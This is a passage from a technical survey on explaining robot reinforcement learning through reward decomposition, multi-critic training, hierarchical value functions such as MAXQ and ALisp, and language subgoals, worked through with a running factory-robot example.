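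These values are faithful, since the agent did choose the wall because of the gold, but they are wrong as predictions, because it never collected any. The gold value will mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast, though it will help an engineer find the fault. The same problem affects research on explanation. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used HRA to train the game-playing agents in their user studies, so the values people saw may not have matched what the agents went on to collect.

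The case for drQ over drSARSA is mainly theoretical, because both learned the best route in Cliffworld and landed safely in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a pad. HRA often crashed the spacecraft, apparently to avoid further penalties for fuel and speed.

The decomposition also showed that, near the pad, the choices of the agents that landed depended almost entirely on shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. The game's designers had added these rewards to help the agent learn. This was unexpected because the choices should have depended on avoiding a crash. Pure potential shaping that ends at a potential of zero could not have affected them, so either the rewards do not meet that definition or the learned values were inaccurate.

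### Turning the parts into reasons

Juozapaitis and colleagues propose two ways to present the parts. A **reward difference explanation** subtracts one action's component values from another's:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason against it. A bar chart of the differences fully explains the comparison.

Suppose the factory robot passes a person when it could have waited. The differences between passing and waiting might be:

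| Component | Passing minus waiting |
|---|---|
| Progress | +3 |
| Smoothness | +2 |
| Comfort | +0.2 |
| Energy | −0.5 |
| Collision | −3.5 |
| **Total** | **+1.2** |

Five bars are easy to read, but a humanoid with 20 reward terms would produce a chart that few people could take in. The **minimal sufficient explanation** keeps only the reasons needed to settle the comparison. It starts with the disadvantage $d$, the total size of all the reasons against the action:

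$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c| = 0.5 + 3.5 = 4$$

The sufficient reasons are the smallest set of positive differences that add up to more than $d$. We can find them by adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds $d$. Progress alone gives 3, which is too little. Progress and smoothness together give 5, so these two are the sufficient reasons and comfort is left out.

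Somebody might then ask why progress alone was not enough. To answer this, Juozapaitis and colleagues add up the sufficient reasons except for the smallest one, which gives the just-insufficient advantage:

$$v = (3 + 2) - 2 = 3$$

The critical counter-reasons are the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds $v$. Collision alone, at 3.5, is enough. An engineer could therefore say, "It passed you because that was better for progress and smoothness, and both were needed to outweigh the higher collision penalty." If the action is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, because there is no trade-off to explain.

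This sentence is short and accurate, but it leaves out how large the risk was. If a collision costs 20, a difference of 3.5 means that passing raises the chance of a collision by at least 17.5 percentage points. Most workers would consider that the most important fact about the decision. The sentence also leaves out that the total favours passing by only 1.2, so a moderate error in the collision estimate would reverse the choice.

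The result also depends on how the designer divides the reward, and the mathematics doesn't determine which division is right. Comfort might be +0.2 because passing hardly affects it, or because +4 for a quieter ride nearly cancels −3.8 for startling people. If those were separate components, startling people would be a larger reason against passing than collision is.

### Robots with continuous actions

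drQ compares the totals for every available action, which a robot with continuous velocities can't do. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore adapted decomposition to actor-critic methods, using a general recipe. The critic gets one output for each reward component. Each output learns from its own reward, using the algorithm's usual update. The algorithm then adds the outputs together, with weights if necessary, and trains the policy network on the total.

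Their version of SAC, SAC-D, avoids HRA's error because every output assumes the same next action, one produced by the current policy network. SAC-D also treats SAC's bonus for randomness as an extra component, so a complete list of reasons for the factory robot would contain progress, collision, energy and randomness. The randomness component matters only in training. MacGlashan and colleagues let the policy network act at random during training but had it output its central action in testing. The critic therefore describes a slightly more erratic robot than the one tested, which is a mild version of drSARSA's problem.

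Simply adding outputs to the critic made the agents perform significantly worse than with ordinary SAC. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to two causes.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a policy network tends to favor actions that a critic has overrated. Suppose one critic estimates 10 for progress and −4 for collision, a total of 6, and the other 8 and −1, a total of 7. Taking the lower number for each component gives 8 and −4, and their total of 4 is lower than either critic's total, so the robot's value estimates become too pessimistic. SAC-D instead finds the critic with the lower total and takes all of its components, here 10 and −4. This **twin-network correction** also keeps the components consistent.

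The other cause is that all the outputs share most of one neural network. An adjustment that improves the collision estimate may make the progress estimate worse, and a component with very large errors can dominate the training. MacGlashan and colleagues used an existing method, CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent), which searches for the adjustment that most helps the component that would otherwise improve least. In their tests, it gave less weight to components with very large errors, but it slowed training. On one walking task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26.

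MacGlashan and colleagues compared the methods on eight simulated tasks, ranging from Lunar Lander to a humanoid, using settings that other researchers had tuned for SAC. Over all eight, SAC-D with CAGrad did slightly better than SAC, with more variation between runs. It did significantly better on a two-legged walker crossing obstacles. They did not set out to improve performance, and they make no strong claim about when to expect a gain.

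Without CAGrad, SAC-D mostly matched SAC but failed badly on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant's falls rarely end an attempt, so the critic had few examples of such endings and made huge errors when they occurred. When the researchers stopped falls from ending attempts, most of the gap with SAC disappeared. They suggest that ordinary SAC does better because positive and negative components partly cancel in the total. A fall that ends the attempt stops both the reward for moving forward and the penalty for moving, so the total changes by less than either part. Rare events are therefore harder to learn with a decomposed critic, and for a factory robot the rarest should include collisions with people.

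The eight tasks were all simulated and had between two and nine reward components, so they don't show whether the method would work for a humanoid with more than 20 components.

### Why a large component can have little influence

A reward difference explanation compares the robot's action with a second one. When the worker asks, "Why didn't you wait?", the second action is waiting. Without such a question, a robot with continuous actions has infinitely many alternatives that could be compared. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure how much each component affects the choice of action, which they call its **influence**.

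Ideally, this would mean removing the component, finding the new best policy, and seeing how far the action moves. Retraining for every component would take far too long, so they consider only the next small adjustment to the action. Let $\bar a$ be the action the policy network chooses, $Q_{\neg i}$ the total without component $i$, and $\lambda$ a step size. The influence of component $i$ is

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\left\|\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\right\|$$

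The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ shows in which direction, and how steeply, the value rises as the action changes. Because the total is a weighted sum, everything but component $i$ cancels:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\left\|\nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\right\|$$

A component's influence is therefore the steepness of its value at the chosen action, multiplied by its weight and the step size, and does not depend on the size of the value.

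Suppose a robot chooses only its forward speed, $v$, and its Q-value is 80 for staying upright, plus $4v$ for progress, minus $2v^2$ for the risk of collision. The total is highest at a speed of 1, where the three components are 80, 4 and −2. Staying upright has zero influence on the choice because it contributes 80 at every speed, although a bar chart of these values would make it look like almost the only thing that matters. Progress and collision have equal influence, because at a speed of 1 progress rises with a slope of 4 and the collision component falls with a slope of 4.

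To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the sum of all the influences. At the peak of the total value, the slopes must cancel, so no component can have a share above one half. In the example, if the policy network chose a speed of 0.5 instead, the slopes would be 4 and −2, and progress would have a share of two thirds. A share above one half therefore means that the action either isn't at the critic's peak or has reached the limit of its range. Such a share reflects the policy network's behavior as well as the robot's priorities.

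A component can also be the reason for an action and still have almost no influence at that action. Suppose the factory robot swings wide to avoid a collision, so wide that a slightly different path would not change the risk. The collision component is then flat at the chosen action, so its influence is close to zero. The ideal definition would capture its role, because without the collision component the robot would take another route. A reward difference explanation comparing swinging wide with going straight would capture it too.

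The measure was still useful for debugging. In one run of the obstacle course, the reward for moving forward had the most influence except at two points, once when the walker was about to fall into a pit and once when it was stuck and stood still rather than fall. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, which suggested that the penalty was keeping the walker from exploring. MacGlashan and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the walker made more progress early on.

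Plain component values also help with debugging, because they reveal errors that a single total would hide. In Lunar Lander, the critic predicted the landing reward poorly in the last moments, because the game gives that reward only some time after touchdown and the agent's observations don't change in between. When MacGlashan and colleagues added a measure of how long the craft had been still, the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns rose from 0.52 to nearly 1. Both they and Juozapaitis and colleagues found positive values for components that could only be penalties.

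Splitting the value function works best with a critic that learns Q-values. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values are less closely linked to decisions when an algorithm trains its policy on the returns it collected, as PPO largely does. They also warn that the values assume the policy stays the same. An engineer who doubles the weight on collisions can recalculate the total immediately, but the new total will not show how the robot would drive after retraining.

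### Later explanation methods

Researchers have since extended the decomposition. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component by time, so an explanation could include when each outcome is expected, such as a collision risk in two seconds and progress in ten. This is especially useful because, with discounting, a small penalty soon and a large one much later can produce the same component value. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to read the Python code of the reward function, identify the meaningful components, and rewrite the function to return them separately. This saves work, but the way the language model divides the reward can change the reasons given in an explanation. Saulières lists several other works that combine component values with another kind of explanation, such as a description of the whole policy.

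*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the components to control an agent. It multiplies each component's value by a weight, and a weight of zero removes that component from the choice of action. Developers can do this during training or afterwards. If they do it only afterwards, the remaining values are still estimates of the reward for following the old policy from the next step on, although the agent will now follow a different one.

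### Separate critics for groups of rewards

To make learning more reliable, many robot designers now train separate critics for different parts of the reward. Few of them mention explanation. In 2025 and 2026, the approach appeared in work on robots that stand up, climb, navigate and carry robotic arms. Most of this work uses PPO, with one critic for each group of reward terms.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, trained a humanoid to get up from the ground, a platform, a wall and a slope. They used four groups: completing the task, the style of the movement, smooth and economical control, and staying upright afterwards. The algorithm uses the critics to compute a separate advantage $\hat A_g$ for each group $g$, then rescales the advantages before adding them up:

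$$\hat A = \sum_g w_g\,\frac{\hat A_g - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the average and the spread of that group's advantages in the current batch of experience. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 94% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on the surface. It never succeeded with a single critic and the same rewards.

Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, trained a four-legged robot to walk while moving an arm, using separate critics for walking, arm movement and the timing of footsteps. In simulation, they multiplied the rewards for walking or for the arm by 5 and by 10. A robot trained with one critic learned only the task with the larger rewards, while one trained with three critics learned both tasks regardless. The three-critic robot could do this because multiplying all of a group's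 rewards by ten also multiplies its advantages and their spread by ten, so the factor cancels in the rescaling formula.

Rescaling each reward group's advantages by their spread is convenient for designers but makes the robot harder to explain. Suppose the spread is 5 for a progress group and 0.5 for a collision group, both averages are zero, and the groups have equal weights. An action has an advantage of +2.5 for progress and −0.4 for collision. The plain sum is +2.1, so the action would look good in an explanation that adds up the parts. After rescaling, the advantages become +0.5 and −0.8, which sum to −0.3, so training makes the action less probable. The robot is no longer learning to maximise the sum of its listed rewards. How it trades one group against another depends on spreads that change throughout training, so an engineer would have to record those as well.

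The groups can also be hard to interpret. *PUMA* (2026) gives a climbing four-legged robot separate critics for the task, foot placement and regularisation (terms that discourage extreme or wasteful movements). *APEX* (2025) separates imitating an animal's or expert's style from everything else. *GUIDE* (2026) uses several critics for a mixture of frequent and rare rewards in navigation. In *TactileStep*, by Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), a humanoid with pressure sensors in its soles has one critic for rewards that arrive at every step and another for those tied to particular events. That division makes sense for learning, but telling a worker that "the rare rewards looked worse" would explain nothing. Even when the groups have clear meanings, PPO's critics don't normally compare one action with another.

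It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the separate critics. Going back to one critic also removes the separate rescaling, so a comparison like the one for standing up changes two things at once. *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) describes a similar problem with a simulated humanoid that reaches for targets. The robot reached them 3.5 times faster with two critics than with one, but the test held its fingers open, and the single-critic policy had spent most of its training moving them. When Yardımcı let that policy move the fingers again, the two-critic policy was 1.3 times faster. The two training runs also differed in their update rules, reward weights and practice tasks, so even the smaller gap may not come from the critics.

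*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest robot counterpart to SAC-D. The system trains real robot arms with a form of SAC, and its critic has one output for completing the task and another for grasping. The idea comes from HRA, but each output estimates future reward under the robot's own policies instead of taking a separate maximum over actions, as HRA's outputs do. Success rose from 60% to 80% on one real task and from 60% to 90% on another. The system also changed how the arm and gripper learn together, so the split critic may account for only part of the improvement.

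Despite its name, an accurate "grasping" value may not show an engineer which arm movement was more likely to end in a good grip. The grasping reward consists of potential shaping, based on the gripper's width or grip force, and a penalty for opening or closing the gripper. If the potential ends at zero, the shaping can't affect which action is better, so the grasping value would favour one arm movement over another only because it led to less opening and closing.

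## Splitting the value function by subtask

The value of a reward component such as progress covers the rest of the trip. If the factory robot drives forward because of its progress value, an engineer still can't tell whether it is going to collect a part or drop one off. **Hierarchical decomposition** instead divides the value by stage of the job, expressing a task's value as a sum of its subtasks' values. The classic method is MAXQ, which Dietterich introduced in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000).

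### How MAXQ divides a task

MAXQ starts from a **task graph**, which a programmer draws up by hand. It lists the subtasks, when each one ends, and which smaller subtasks or basic actions each one may use. For the factory robot it might look like this:

| Subtask | Ends when | May use |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver (the whole job) | the part is in storage | Fetch, Store, Recharge |
| Fetch | the robot has a part | Navigate to a machine, Dock, Load |
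| Store | the part is in storage | Navigate to storage, Unload |
| Recharge | the battery is full | Navigate to the charger, Plug in |
| Navigate | the robot is at its target | Forward, Left, Right |

The programmer can also give each subtask a **pseudo-reward**, an invented score that ranks the states in which the subtask could end. The robot then learns what to choose within each subtask. It runs the result like a program with subroutines. Deliver calls Fetch, Fetch calls Navigate, and Navigate chooses moves until the robot reaches the machine and control returns to Fetch. At any moment, the list of unfinished subtasks is already a simple explanation of what the robot is doing. For example, it is moving forward to reach machine 2, so that it can fetch a part and deliver it.

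The values follow the same structure. Take a parent subtask $i$ that calls a child $a$ in state $s$. The rewards the parent collects fall into those that arrive while the child is running and those that arrive afterwards, so

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while the child runs, and the **completion function** $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected reward for finishing the parent after the child ends. If the child is a basic action, $V$ is its immediate reward. If it is a subtask, $V$ is the Q-value of the child its own policy selects, which splits in the same way until it reaches a basic action.

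Suppose every action costs 1, a completed delivery earns 30, and there is no discounting. The robot is five moves from the machine. Docking and loading will take two actions, and storing the part another ten, so the last stage is worth $30 - 10 = 20$. Working upwards from the next move:

$$V(\text{Forward}) = -1$$

$$V(\text{Navigate}) = -1 - 4 = -5$$

$$V(\text{Fetch}) = -5 - 2 = -7$$

$$V(\text{Deliver}) = -7 + 20 = 13$$

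The value of 13 is therefore the sum of −1 for the next move, −4 to finish navigating, −2 to finish fetching and +20 to finish the delivery.

As before, these values give reasons only when compared with an alternative, and each level of the hierarchy has its own alternatives:

| Question | Where the robot chooses | Its choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why move forward? | Navigate | Forward: −1 − 4 = −5 | Left: −1 − 6 = −7 |
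| Why navigate? | Fetch | Navigate: −5 − 2 = −7 | Load now: −10 − 7 = −17 |
| Why fetch? | Deliver | Fetch: −7 + 20 = 13 | Recharge: −12 + 13 = 1 |

(Loading away from a machine fails here and gives a reward of −10, like an illegal pickup in Dietterich's example.) Someone who asks why the robot moved forward doesn't need to hear about the delivery, because the −2 and the +20 are the same whether it goes forward or left. This is the main attraction of MAXQ for explanation. But the −4 doesn't show whether the remaining penalty is for time, energy or the risk of hitting someone. Reward decomposition would show this.

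The table also assumes that the robot is making all three choices now. In ordinary MAXQ, a subtask keeps control until it ends. If the battery drops on the way to the machine, the robot keeps navigating even if Recharge has become the better option, and the current values no longer explain why. Dietterich describes an alternative in which the robot evaluates every path through the task graph before each move and takes the first action of the best one. He proves that the resulting policy is never worse than the hierarchical one. The comparison would then determine every move, but the values would tend to be too low because they would still be calculated as if the robot went back to finishing each subtask before switching.

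### What each subtask can ignore

Dietterich's example is a taxi in a 5-by-5 grid that picks up a passenger at one of four places and drops them at another. The problem has 500 possible states, so ordinary Q-learning would store 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in each state. MAXQ would store 14,000, because every subtask needs its own tables.

The route to a given corner is the same whether or not the taxi is carrying a passenger. **State abstraction** lets a subtask ignore information that doesn't affect it. When Navigate ignores the passenger's location and destination, it needs 400 completion values instead of 8,000. Dietterich gives five conditions under which a subtask can safely ignore information, and applying them all reduces the total to 632 values.

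State abstraction was meant to speed up learning, but it is also useful for explanation. If Navigate has no access to the robot's load, the load cannot be why the robot turned left on its way to a given target. An engineer can rule it out by reading the task graph, which would not be possible with a single network that receives every input.

Some of the savings come from subtasks that always end in the same place. However far the taxi drives to reach a passenger, it finishes at the passenger's location, so the value of the rest of the job doesn't depend on where the taxi started. With discounting, it does depend on the starting point, because a longer drive delays the fare and so lowers its value. Dietterich concludes that MAXQ is less effective with discounting, which robot learning normally uses.

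A fuel tank causes a different problem. Suppose the taxi receives a penalty of 20 if it runs out of fuel. The top level should handle fuel, since it decides when to fill up, and Navigate should only have to find the route. But the penalty arrives during a move, so Navigate's expected reward depends on the fuel level. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to split the reward between levels. The penalty for moving goes to the moves, and the penalty for running out of fuel goes to the top level. This is a form of reward decomposition in which each component is assigned to the subtask that can act on it.

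### Finishing a subtask well or finishing the job well

A subtask that ignores everything outside it can make the robot perform worse overall. Dietterich illustrates this with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, with a penalty of 1 per move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If the robot is four moves from the upper door and two from the lower, the upper route takes six moves and the lower takes eight. But a subtask called Exit, which ends at either door, will choose the lower door because it is closer.

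This robot is **recursively optimal**: each subtask's policy is the best one given its children's policies, regardless of what happens after the subtask ends. A **hierarchically optimal** robot follows the best policy the task graph allows, so it would use the upper door. The task graph may rule out the best possible policy, so neither robot is necessarily optimal overall. Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy when values are stored in tables. He accepts the weaker standard because it allows each subtask's policy to be learned independently of its context, and both the reuse of subtasks and most of the state abstraction depend on that.

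Pseudo-rewards of −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for the lower one would lead Exit to choose the correct door. But the programmer would have to know these values in advance, when the purpose of learning is to find them. In practice, Dietterich gave successful endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty such as −100.

Pseudo-rewards also complicate the explanation. Since they aren't real rewards, MAXQ stores two completion values for every choice, one that includes them and one that doesn't. It uses the first to choose the action and passes the second up to the parent. The terms that add up to 13 may therefore differ from the terms MAXQ used to choose the move, so an engineer who wants to explain the move needs the values that include pseudo-rewards.

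Termination conditions that sound sensible can also cause serious failures. Suppose the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back out, the Exit subtask sends it in again, and the cycle repeats forever. Dietterich says that such mistakes are easy to make. Someone reading the task graph would see two well-named subtasks and could miss the fault in the termination condition.

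### The third term in ALisp

ALisp is a programming language in which a programmer writes part of a robot's program and leaves some choices for learning to fill in. It aims at hierarchical optimality, so it can't ignore what happens after a subroutine ends. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, write its Q-value for a choice $u$ as

$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_r(\omega,u) + Q_c(\omega,u) + Q_e(\omega,u)$$

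where $\omega$ combines the state of the world with the robot's place in the program. The first term is the reward while $u$ is running and the second is the reward for finishing the current subroutine, as in MAXQ. The third, $Q_e$, is all the reward after the subroutine exits. For the factory robot choosing its next move, the terms are −1, −4 and $-2 + 20 = 18$, which again add up to 13.

The new term matters when different moves lead to different exits. Suppose Navigate can end on either side of the machine. The far side takes two more moves to reach, but it faces the aisle to storage and saves four moves later:

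| Route | Next move | Finish navigating | After Navigate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near side | −1 | −4 | 18 | 13 |
| Far side | −1 | −6 | 22 | 15 |

MAXQ without pseudo-rewards compares −5 with −7 and chooses the near side, while ALisp compares 13 with 15 and chooses the far side. The ALisp robot does the job better, but the navigation terms can't explain to a worker why it took the longer route, because they favor the near side. The reason is entirely in $Q_e$, which includes everything from loading to the end of the program.

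Marthi and colleagues object to $Q_e$ because it is hard to learn. It can depend on almost every variable in the problem, in which case the number of values to learn grows exponentially with the number of variables. But leaving it out can also lead to worse decisions. In a simulated taxi problem with two passengers and 15,552 states, a recursively optimal learner performed slightly worse than two hierarchically optimal ones because it was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places. "This passenger pays well" would have accurately explained why the taxi made that mistake.

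They solve this by calculating $Q_e$ from the levels above. The child learns how likely each exit is, and the parent supplies the value of each exit, using its own $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ and those of its parent. The method was meant to speed up learning, but it also recovers the missing reason. The far side's value of 22 splits into −2 for loading and +24 for the rest of the delivery, compared with −2 and +20 for the near side. An engineer could now say that the far side makes the trip to storage four moves shorter.

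$Q_e$ has no effect on the choice if every route ends in exactly the same state, because it then adds the same amount to each option and only the local terms differ. This holds for a taxi driving to a single square, but not if the state also includes the fuel level, since different routes leave different amounts in the tank. Marthi and colleagues expect the condition to hold rarely in practice.

Marthi and colleagues also describe a case that undermines state abstraction. A taxi is approaching a fork between a slow, safe road and a fast one with cliffs. Traffic builds up over time and never slows the taxi down, but the taxi will incur a toll if traffic is heavy when the passenger gets out. If traffic rises enough before the fork, the fast road becomes worth the risk. The current traffic therefore affects which road the taxi will choose later, and so the value of what it does now. They see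 no way to handle such cases exactly while keeping the values compact.

Newer designs involve the same choice. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) considers agents that choose their own goals and decide when they have finished them. If the value function counts rewards only until a goal ends, two actions that finish the goal for the same reward get the same value, even if one leaves the agent trapped. Counting later rewards as well distinguishes the two actions, but makes every local decision depend on the distant future again.

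### Robots that set their own waypoints

Robot arms have neither the taxi's small set of six actions nor its complete view of the world, and their designers have mostly kept the hierarchy but dropped the sum of values. Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) designed *Dot-to-Dot*, a hierarchy of this kind, to make a robot arm explainable. A high-level policy takes the scene and the final goal and picks a subgoal, such as a point on the table where a cube should go next. A low-level policy network receives the subgoal and moves the gripper. They tested it in simulation on an arm that pushes or lifts a cube and on a robot hand that turns a cube in its fingers.

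Early in training, the subgoals are random points close to the cube, so they are easy to reach. The last subgoal of each attempt is always the real goal. Both levels also learn from failed attempts through relabelling, in which the algorithm replays an attempt as though the place where the cube ended up had been the goal. Over five training runs, Dot-to-Dot learned to push the cube slightly more slowly than a non-hierarchical method with the same relabelling, and learned to lift it slightly faster.

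To explain the robot's choice of subgoal, Beyret and colleagues put the cube and its goal at opposite corners of the table and mapped the high-level Q-value of every possible subgoal. The map was almost flat after one round of training, but by the end it had a clear peak about halfway between the cube and the goal. The map is easy to read and shows that the robot had learned a sensible waypoint. They write that the subgoal is the highest point on the map, but they also describe the high level as an actor-critic. If so, a policy network picks the subgoal and may not choose the highest point.

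The map doesn't explain how the gripper moves, and the low level doesn't always reach the subgoal the high level sets. In one example, the robot hand ran out of time before reaching its subgoal, then reached the final goal anyway. Beyret and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, because the subgoal had brought the cube closer. But for a person standing next to the robot, the displayed subgoal would have been a wrong prediction. The researchers didn't test the system on a real robot or ask anyone to use the explanations.

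*Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (Christen, Jendele and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that makes a robot's choice of waypoint more transparent, although its purpose was to help robots cope with new layouts. The planning layer gives every point on a map a value, multiplies it by an estimate of how easily the robot can get there, and sends the robot to the point with the highest result. Since this calculation selects the waypoint, an engineer can use it to see whether the robot rejected a point because it had a low value or because it was hard to reach.

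The map is available only to the planning layer, which has no access to the joint data used by the control layer. As with Dietterich's state abstraction, this rules out some explanations. For example, the angle of a knee can't be why the robot chose a waypoint. The separation also let Christen and colleagues train the planner on a simple rolling ball and transfer it to a simulated humanoid. Two earlier hierarchical methods, whose layers all shared the same inputs, succeeded in 82% and 91% of runs in a simple training maze, but in none when the researchers reversed, flipped or rotated the task. The control layer is still a neural network trained with an actor-critic method, and the value map doesn't explain the movements this layer produces.

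### Goals as context for reward components

Subgoals can also make reward decomposition easier to interpret. In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz and colleagues simulated a robot that has to visit one place on its left and one on its right, with an obstacle towards the left. The robot moves in 25-centimetre steps, and its Q-values have two components, navigation and obstacle. They first trained it without a hierarchy, using drQ.

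From the middle of the arena, the robot slightly preferred to step right, and its obstacle values were low. It might have been heading right, where the obstacle doesn't matter, or stepping away from the obstacle before going left, in which case someone might want to intervene. The component values were consistent with both possibilities. When the researchers changed the robot's input to show that it had already visited the right-hand place, the obstacle values rose noticeably. The values had depended on the robot's destination, but the explanation didn't show this.

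They then added a high level that picks a destination from an 11-by-11 grid and passes it to the low level. When the destination was beyond the obstacle, the robot stepped sideways because of the obstacle component. When the destination was on the clear side, the robot drove straight there. The obstacle value for the same step from the same position was ten times as large in the first case as in the second. An engineer who knew the destination could tell that both values were reasonable.

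This is the closest of these systems to a full explanation, because it gives both the stage of the job and the trade-off within it. The low level still uses drQ, so the values determine the move. But the high level has an undivided reward, so it doesn't explain why the robot visits one place before the other. Rietz and colleagues designed the hierarchy by hand and judged the explanations themselves, without a user study. They also warn that a low obstacle value is ambiguous even when the destination is known, because the robot may have learned to avoid the obstacle perfectly or may not have learned about it yet.

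### Subgoals in words

Much recent work on robots expresses subgoals in language. One network generates an instruction from the scene, and a second, usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, converts the instruction and camera images into robot actions. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives the example of Hi Robot, which breaks "make me a sandwich" into steps such as "open the bread bag". In another system, $\pi_{0.5}$, a single model generates both the subtask and the movements for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that people can both read and correct such subgoals.

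Engineers usually train vision-language-action (VLA) models to copy demonstrations, so most robots that use them have no value function to decompose. Some do use reinforcement learning, as in *Beyond Flat Policies* (2026), where a planner writes the subgoal before the robot acts. The robot receives a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise, so the subgoals are not scored separately.

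*SeeQ* (2026) comes closer to MAXQ. Its Q-function first outputs the current subtask in words, then estimates the expected return for that subtask alone. A separate policy proposes several actions, and the robot performs the one with the highest estimate. This method improved existing policies on four real two-armed tasks across two kinds of robot, including some with soft objects and some with many stages.

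The real robot uses SeeQ's values to choose between proposed actions, so an explanation based on them could be faithful in a way that one from an ordinary critic is not. But it can't explain why the policy proposed those actions rather than others. SeeQ also shares a limitation with MAXQ, because a value that ends with the subtask could favour a grip that picks up a cloth quickly but makes it harder to fold.

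A clear subgoal doesn't guarantee a matching action. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), the high level correctly output "grasp the screw", but the low level picked up the wrong object every time because it failed to identify the screw. The high level could command it to drop the object but had no reliable way to correct it. Anyone reading the subgoals would have thought the robot understood its task. The researchers' remedy was to let the high level also use other kinds of command, such as "move up and left". These describe a movement, so they are easier for the low level to follow but give less information about the purpose.

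*Do What You Say* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch between a robot's written plan and the result of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". In most of the failures in its tests, the plan was sound but the robot did not carry it out correctly.

Even when the plan and the action match, the plan may not have caused the action. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tests this by stopping a model partway through its written reasoning and making it act immediately. If the action is very different from the one it would have taken after finishing, the rest of the reasoning mattered. On a set of simulated tasks, the model chose much the same action even when it wrote no reasoning at all. The paper suggests this is because its base model had originally learned to act without reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement between the reasoning and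 the action isn't enough, and checks each step, starting with whether the robot described the scene correctly. For example, a robot that reports a clear aisle and then drives down it is acting consistently with its reasoning, even if someone is standing in the aisle.

### Where the readable parts come from

Saulières counts hierarchical policies among the policies that people can interpret directly. For MAXQ this is true because a person wrote the hierarchy and named its subtasks. Dietterich compares the task graph to a computer program and says that MAXQ has no way of learning it. If the programmer had called Fetch "subtask 2", the robot would have learned the same values and behaved the same way, but the explanation would have been much harder to understand.

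Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, show how much people may have to supply to make a robot's goals readable. They build every goal for a block-moving robot from facts about where things are and what the robot is touching, and they assume it can already detect those facts. The approach beat several alternatives in their tests, but somebody has to choose the facts for each new kind of work.

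Robots can also discover their own subgoals, and there is no reason to expect those subgoals to have names. Many methods place the subgoal in a **latent space**, where it is a list of numbers that has no meaning outside the networks that exchange it. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model steers the robot with such a code, although the model could have written a sentence instead. Murphy warns that, without extra constraints, an agent that defines its own goals might end every goal after one step or never end one, and that its goals might duplicate each other or be impossible to reach. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists interpretable subgoals as a problem for future research.

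Later work has made some progress, though not on robots. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) trains agents to find subgoals that depend on only a few features of the screen. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, researchers can draw a box around the part of the image that determines whether the agent has reached its subgoal, but a person still has to work out what that part represents. *Option Discovery Using LLM-guided Semantic Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids that step by having a language model derive named subgoals from human instructions before the agent learns to reach them. Each name describes what the agent was supposed to learn, so someone still has to check whether it did.

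Even if every subtask is perfectly named, a hierarchy doesn't explain how the robot moves within a subtask. *WayTrace* (2026) guides a robot through city streets by passing written instructions from a language model to a network on the robot, which draws the path to follow. The paper states that this keeps every decision interpretable, which is fair for the instructions, but a network still decides how to draw the path. In the factory, a worker could learn from the hierarchy that the robot is driving to the far side of machine 2 because it will be quicker to reach storage from there. If the worker wants to know why it passed so close to them on the way, the explanation has to come from inside Navigate, which on most real robots is a policy network.

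## Recovering what the robot expects to happen

A worker who knows the robot's subgoal knows where it is heading, but not what it expects to happen on the way. A Q-value is an average over possible futures. Here, the robot's expectation means the mixture of futures that went into that average during learning, but only the average remains after training.

The factory robot assigns a value of 16.3 to going round the worker, a safe trip that reaches the goal on the fifth step. A shortcut that reaches the goal on the third step, but hits someone on the second step about one time in 21, has the same value. Splitting the value by reward component would distinguish the two, because only the shortcut has a collision value, but it wouldn't show where the robot expects to go or when the collision might happen.

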